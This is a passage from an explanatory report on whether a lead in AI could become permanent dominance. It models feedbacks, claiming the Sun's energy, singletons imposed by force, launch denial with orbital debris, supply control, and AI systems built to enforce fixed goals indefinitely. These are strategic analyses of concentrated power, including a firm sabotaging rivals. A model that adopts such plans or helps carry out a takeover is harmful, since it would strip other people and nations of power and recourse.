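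A leader that starts 65% ahead has an x of 0.5. If x rose by 0.5 a year, the leader's technology would be about 245 times its rival's after ten years. If x instead grew at a yearly rate of 0.5 times its current value, the ratio would be about 10^32, even without the other feedbacks. That is nearly the 33 orders of magnitude by which Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could grow if people captured all of the Sun's energy.

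Such numbers are possible because the equations are linear and their terms never change, so no ceiling can slow the leader. Sytsma describes the linear equations as a first approximation and says that the results aren't forecasts. In one of the report's examples, called a scaling wall, the rivals converge because the gaps shrink quickly and the links between them are weak. But those gaps tend to close from the start, whereas with a real ceiling, a lead could reinforce itself for years before it began to shrink.

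How long the feedback lasts would then matter as much as its strength. Suppose a is 0.25, the leader starts 65% ahead and there are no other feedbacks. After about nine years, the leader's technology would be 100 times as advanced as its rival's. If a instead fell to −0.14 after five years, the lead would peak at less than sixfold and shrink to about 24% by year 20. Such a change might come early. In Davidson and Houlden's model of AI software, under the median value of r, progress stops accelerating only a sixth of the way to the ceiling. Ord, in the Forethought paper on intelligence explosions, also expects superexponential progress to end once developers can no longer shorten the time between AI generations.

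The model is more useful for showing which feedbacks to measure before saturation than how likely dominance is. Its most informative result is the hardware route, which shows that a lead can grow even if the follower keeps copying the technology. Comparing only the leader's and follower's AI models would miss the growing gap in chips and income.

But even the hardware route depends on improving technology. At a ceiling, using more AI would no longer improve the technology, so p would fall to zero. In the ranges that Sytsma used, the hardware gap would then shrink, though it could do so slowly. If d is −0.2, m is 0.05 and the technology gap has already closed, a hundredfold hardware gap would take almost five years to shrink to tenfold, and about 26 years to shrink until the leader had only 10% more hardware.

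## Whether a temporary lead can be made permanent

At a technological ceiling, a follower can close a gap in the amount of hardware only if it can get the energy and materials to build more. Two countries with equally advanced chips, robots and solar panels would produce in proportion to the energy, matter and territory they held. If one held nine times as much as the other, it would produce about nine times as much, and the other could not catch up by copying because it would already have the same technology.

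Almost all land on Earth already has an owner, so a leader that wanted most of it would have to buy or conquer it, whereas nearly everything beyond Earth is unclaimed.

### Claiming the Sun's energy

In a Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson argues that a leader could keep its advantage after technology levelled off by claiming the nearly all of the Sun's light that misses the Earth. Davidson also mentions claiming the high seas and patents, but these are far smaller.

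How much the leader gains depends on how countries divide the new resources. Suppose the United States holds 25% of the world's productive resources but, thanks to better AI, produces 60% of world output when collecting the Sun's energy becomes practical. If no country claims any sunlight, the others catch up in technology and the American share falls back to about 25%. If each country claims sunlight in proportion to its output, the United States gets 60% and keeps that share, because resources on Earth are negligible by comparison. If the largest economy can take nearly all the sunlight, it might end up with 99%.

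Proportional claiming therefore only preserves a lead that a country has gained some other way, while winner-takes-all claiming turns a modest lead into dominance. Davidson doesn't settle which is more likely. Countries that expected to be left with 1% would have strong reason to resist. The leader might reassure them with a binding promise to respect their sovereignty, but these countries would soon be too weak to enforce it.

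The leader's share also depends on when the resource is divided. In the earlier example of growth that accelerates into a ceiling, the leader got 99% of an unclaimed resource if it was divided at the peak of its lead, but barely more than half if it was divided eleven months later. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement in space, and restricting claims there, to keep options open. A delay would help followers if they were already catching up, but would help the leader if its lead were still growing.

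### The company that outgrows the world

Davidson's example of a company with a nine-month monopoly on the best AI shows how quickly a small owner of capital could become the largest. If the company started with $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. The rest of the world would have about $400 trillion, so the company would own 56% of the total.

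The result depends on several assumptions:

- The company keeps its monopoly on the best AI for the whole period. Davidson suggests that it might do so by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals.
- It already has $1 trillion of suitable capital when the nine months begin. That is more than the US government spends on physical capital in a year.
- Its capital doubles every month without a pause. If each doubling took six weeks, the company would finish with $64 trillion, or 14% of the total.
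- The rest of the world stands still. If everyone else's capital doubled once, the company's share would be 39%.
- No government intervenes.

The last assumption is the hardest to believe. After six months the company would own $64 trillion of factories, all on some government's territory, and it would still be much smaller than the rest of the world. In Katja Grace's reading group on *Superintelligence*, Christiano argued that a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking everyone else's.

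A 56% share also wouldn't be permanent. Once the monopoly ended, other owners would have equally good AI and 44% of the world's capital. The company would need to use its majority for something those owners couldn't undo, such as claiming most of the Sun's energy or taking control of a government.

### Force

A leader could also stop its rivals from catching up. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would both be singletons. Bostrom argues that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could form a singleton by using its superior technology to hold others back, especially in areas essential to its security.

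Today, a leading state usually loses its position when it stagnates and rivals overtake it, and their success gives its people a model for reform. A singleton would have no rivals. Bostrom thinks it might be stable forever if surveillance and mind control could prevent challenges from within, though wider use of cryptography could make central control harder. He also warns that creating a singleton by force would be harmful and risky if the opponents still had significant power.

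The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years but did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Members of Grace's reading group disagreed about whether it could have. One argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking at once and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. A country may therefore lose its lead in weapons either because it can't win a war quickly enough or because it isn't willing to start one.

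Space may offer a less violent way to exclude rivals. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) reports that the American company SpaceX launches nearly 80% of all payload sent into space. In a Forethought podcast (2026), Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX's new Starship rocket could raise the American share of launch capacity to about 99%. They consider whether the United States could then stop rivals from following. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it.

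Filling Earth's orbit with debris would be a cruder method. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) gives a worst-case formula that assumes every hit destroys the rocket. By that formula, 10,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized particles would hit a rocket 1.7 times on average on its way up, so only about 18% would get through. But followers could shield their rockets, and the leader would have to keep replacing the particles as they fell. The debris would also destroy the leader's own satellites. This method could work only for a leader that already had a self-sustaining base further out, and even then it would probably not work for long.

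### Control of supply

A leader that controlled the supply of advanced chips, or of AI itself, could decide how fast others progressed. This control would last only until someone else could make a substitute. At the technological ceiling, every country would know how to make the best possible chips, so withholding them would no longer work unless the leader also controlled the materials or the energy. Controlling supply is therefore mainly a way to gain time to secure a more lasting advantage.

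Many of the suppliers are also independent of the leader. ASML, for example, could refuse to sell its chip-printing machines on the leader's terms and wait a few months to deal with the follower. To prevent too much power from accumulating in one place, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

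*Tom Davidson's Shortform* suggests ways for medium-sized countries to protect their access to the best AI. They could host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, invest heavily in the leading AI companies, or use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive for the seller. These measures make exclusion less attractive, but a government determined to dominate might still cut them off.

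### Institutions that outlast their founders

Regimes change when dictators die, successors change their minds or officials reinterpret laws. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI could remove these sources of change. A dominant power that wanted to fix a constitution forever could train an AI to understand and enforce it, then make every military and police robot obey that AI. It could store copies of the AI in many places in case one was destroyed. It could also reload the original to check that the working AI still had the same goals after learning and changing.

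Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) concludes that such institutions could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This claim is about technical possibility, and it depends on people learning to give an AI precise goals and verify them, which current methods can't do reliably. Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Even if he is right, a lead that lasted a billion years would be permanent for any human purpose.

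A leader wouldn't need all this technology at the start. In MacAskill's example, a world government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to develop the means to stay for another 20, and then uses those 20 years to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". But each step has to succeed, and if each had a 90% chance, the government would have only about a 35% chance of completing ten. It would have to become more secure as it went along, which MacAskill thinks better technology would allow.

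The same methods could also preserve equality. Two countries could sign a treaty and have AI enforce it in both, if each could check that the other's military and police systems obeyed the treaty. Countries could also keep each other out without a treaty if defence became much easier than attack. A follower could then hold what it had against a much stronger leader, but couldn't take anything the leader had claimed first.

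### What rivals can do beforehand

Kokotajlo reports hearing the objection that coalitions will form against whoever is ahead. Rivals might also agree to share future resources while they are still unsure who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of dominating. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets one, or they can agree to take 5,000 each.

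Suppose each side values every tenfold increase in resources equally. If its chance of winning is p, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed

10,000^p

units. At even odds that is only 100 units, so both sides should strongly prefer 5,000. A side with a 90% chance of winning should still accept an even split, since its gamble is worth about 4,000 units. At 93% the gamble is worth about 5,200, and the likely winner would demand more than half. An even split is therefore possible only while the outcome is in real doubt.

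The result depends on how much each side dislikes risk. A government that valued 10,000 units twice as much as 5,000 would find a gamble at even odds just as good as the deal. A ruler who wanted dominance for its own sake would prefer the gamble.

The agreement would also be hard to enforce, because reputation and sanctions mean little to a country about to become dominant. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace, so that neither could gain a decisive lead with a single violation and each would have time to retaliate. Each might also leave itself open to sabotage, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences to keep both sides vulnerable. A related proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, relies on the threat that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed about to give one state dominance. These arrangements would fail if a country could build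 the decisive technology in secret.

### How long the lead has to last

The best Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and claiming the Sun's energy would take far longer. The post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* discusses a 2013 plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg to dismantle Mercury and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a group of solar collectors around the Sun, in about 36 years. A commenter replies that they assumed slow construction. If an industrial colony of a billion kilograms doubled every month, it would reach roughly the mass of Mercury in about four years.

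The leader doesn't have to stay ahead in technology for the whole project, because starting earlier may be enough. Suppose the leader starts seven months before the follower. Their colonies begin at the same size, grow equally fast and stop when together they have used up the planet. By the lag rule, the lead ratio is 2^(lag / doubling time).

| Doubling time | Time to grow 100-trillion-fold | Leader's share with a seven-month head start |
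|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 years | 99% |
| 3 months | 12 years | 83% |
| 6 months | 23 years | 69% |
| 1 year | 47 years | 60% |

If rivals claim shares in proportion to their size and double in size every month, the result is nearly the same as winner-takes-all. With yearly doubling, a follower seven months behind still gets 40%. A lead in AI helps only if the leader uses it to start construction earlier. The post's forecast is that construction will begin between 2035 and 2060, and if the follower has caught up by then, both can start at the same time.

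A late starter can also start bigger. By the post's calculation, the first builder's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years, so a rival would have to spend $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. Manufacturing so many collectors might take too long, according to the post, but a large country could easily afford them. The first builder might try to hide its work, but the post's estimate is that this has only about a 20% chance of succeeding, and even then not for long.

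Collectors around the Sun would also need defending, because a rival could build its own closer in and block the sunlight from reaching the first builder's. The post treats this as a reason to expect a single winner, since the best design could survive in the closest orbit, though that winner might not be whoever started first.

Davidson, commenting on the post, suspects that the contest might be over before it reaches space, because growth on Earth alone could produce a decisive advantage. In that case, the months just after the AI breakthrough would matter more than the decades of construction.

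A follower could lose most of the Sun's energy without becoming poor. Even 1% of the Sun's output is about 190 billion times as much energy as people use today. The follower could live well on that if the leader left it alone, but it probably couldn't defend itself against the leader.

For resources beyond the solar system, the irreversible step could be very short. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. The spacecraft could carry AI and robots to build industry there. A follower with 1% of the Sun's energy would need a hundred times as long, but that might still be only days or weeks. If each star belonged to whoever arrived first, and they could always defend it, those few weeks could determine who owned the galaxy. The follower would lose almost nothing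 from the same delay if the two sides had agreed beforehand to divide the stars equally and could enforce the agreement.
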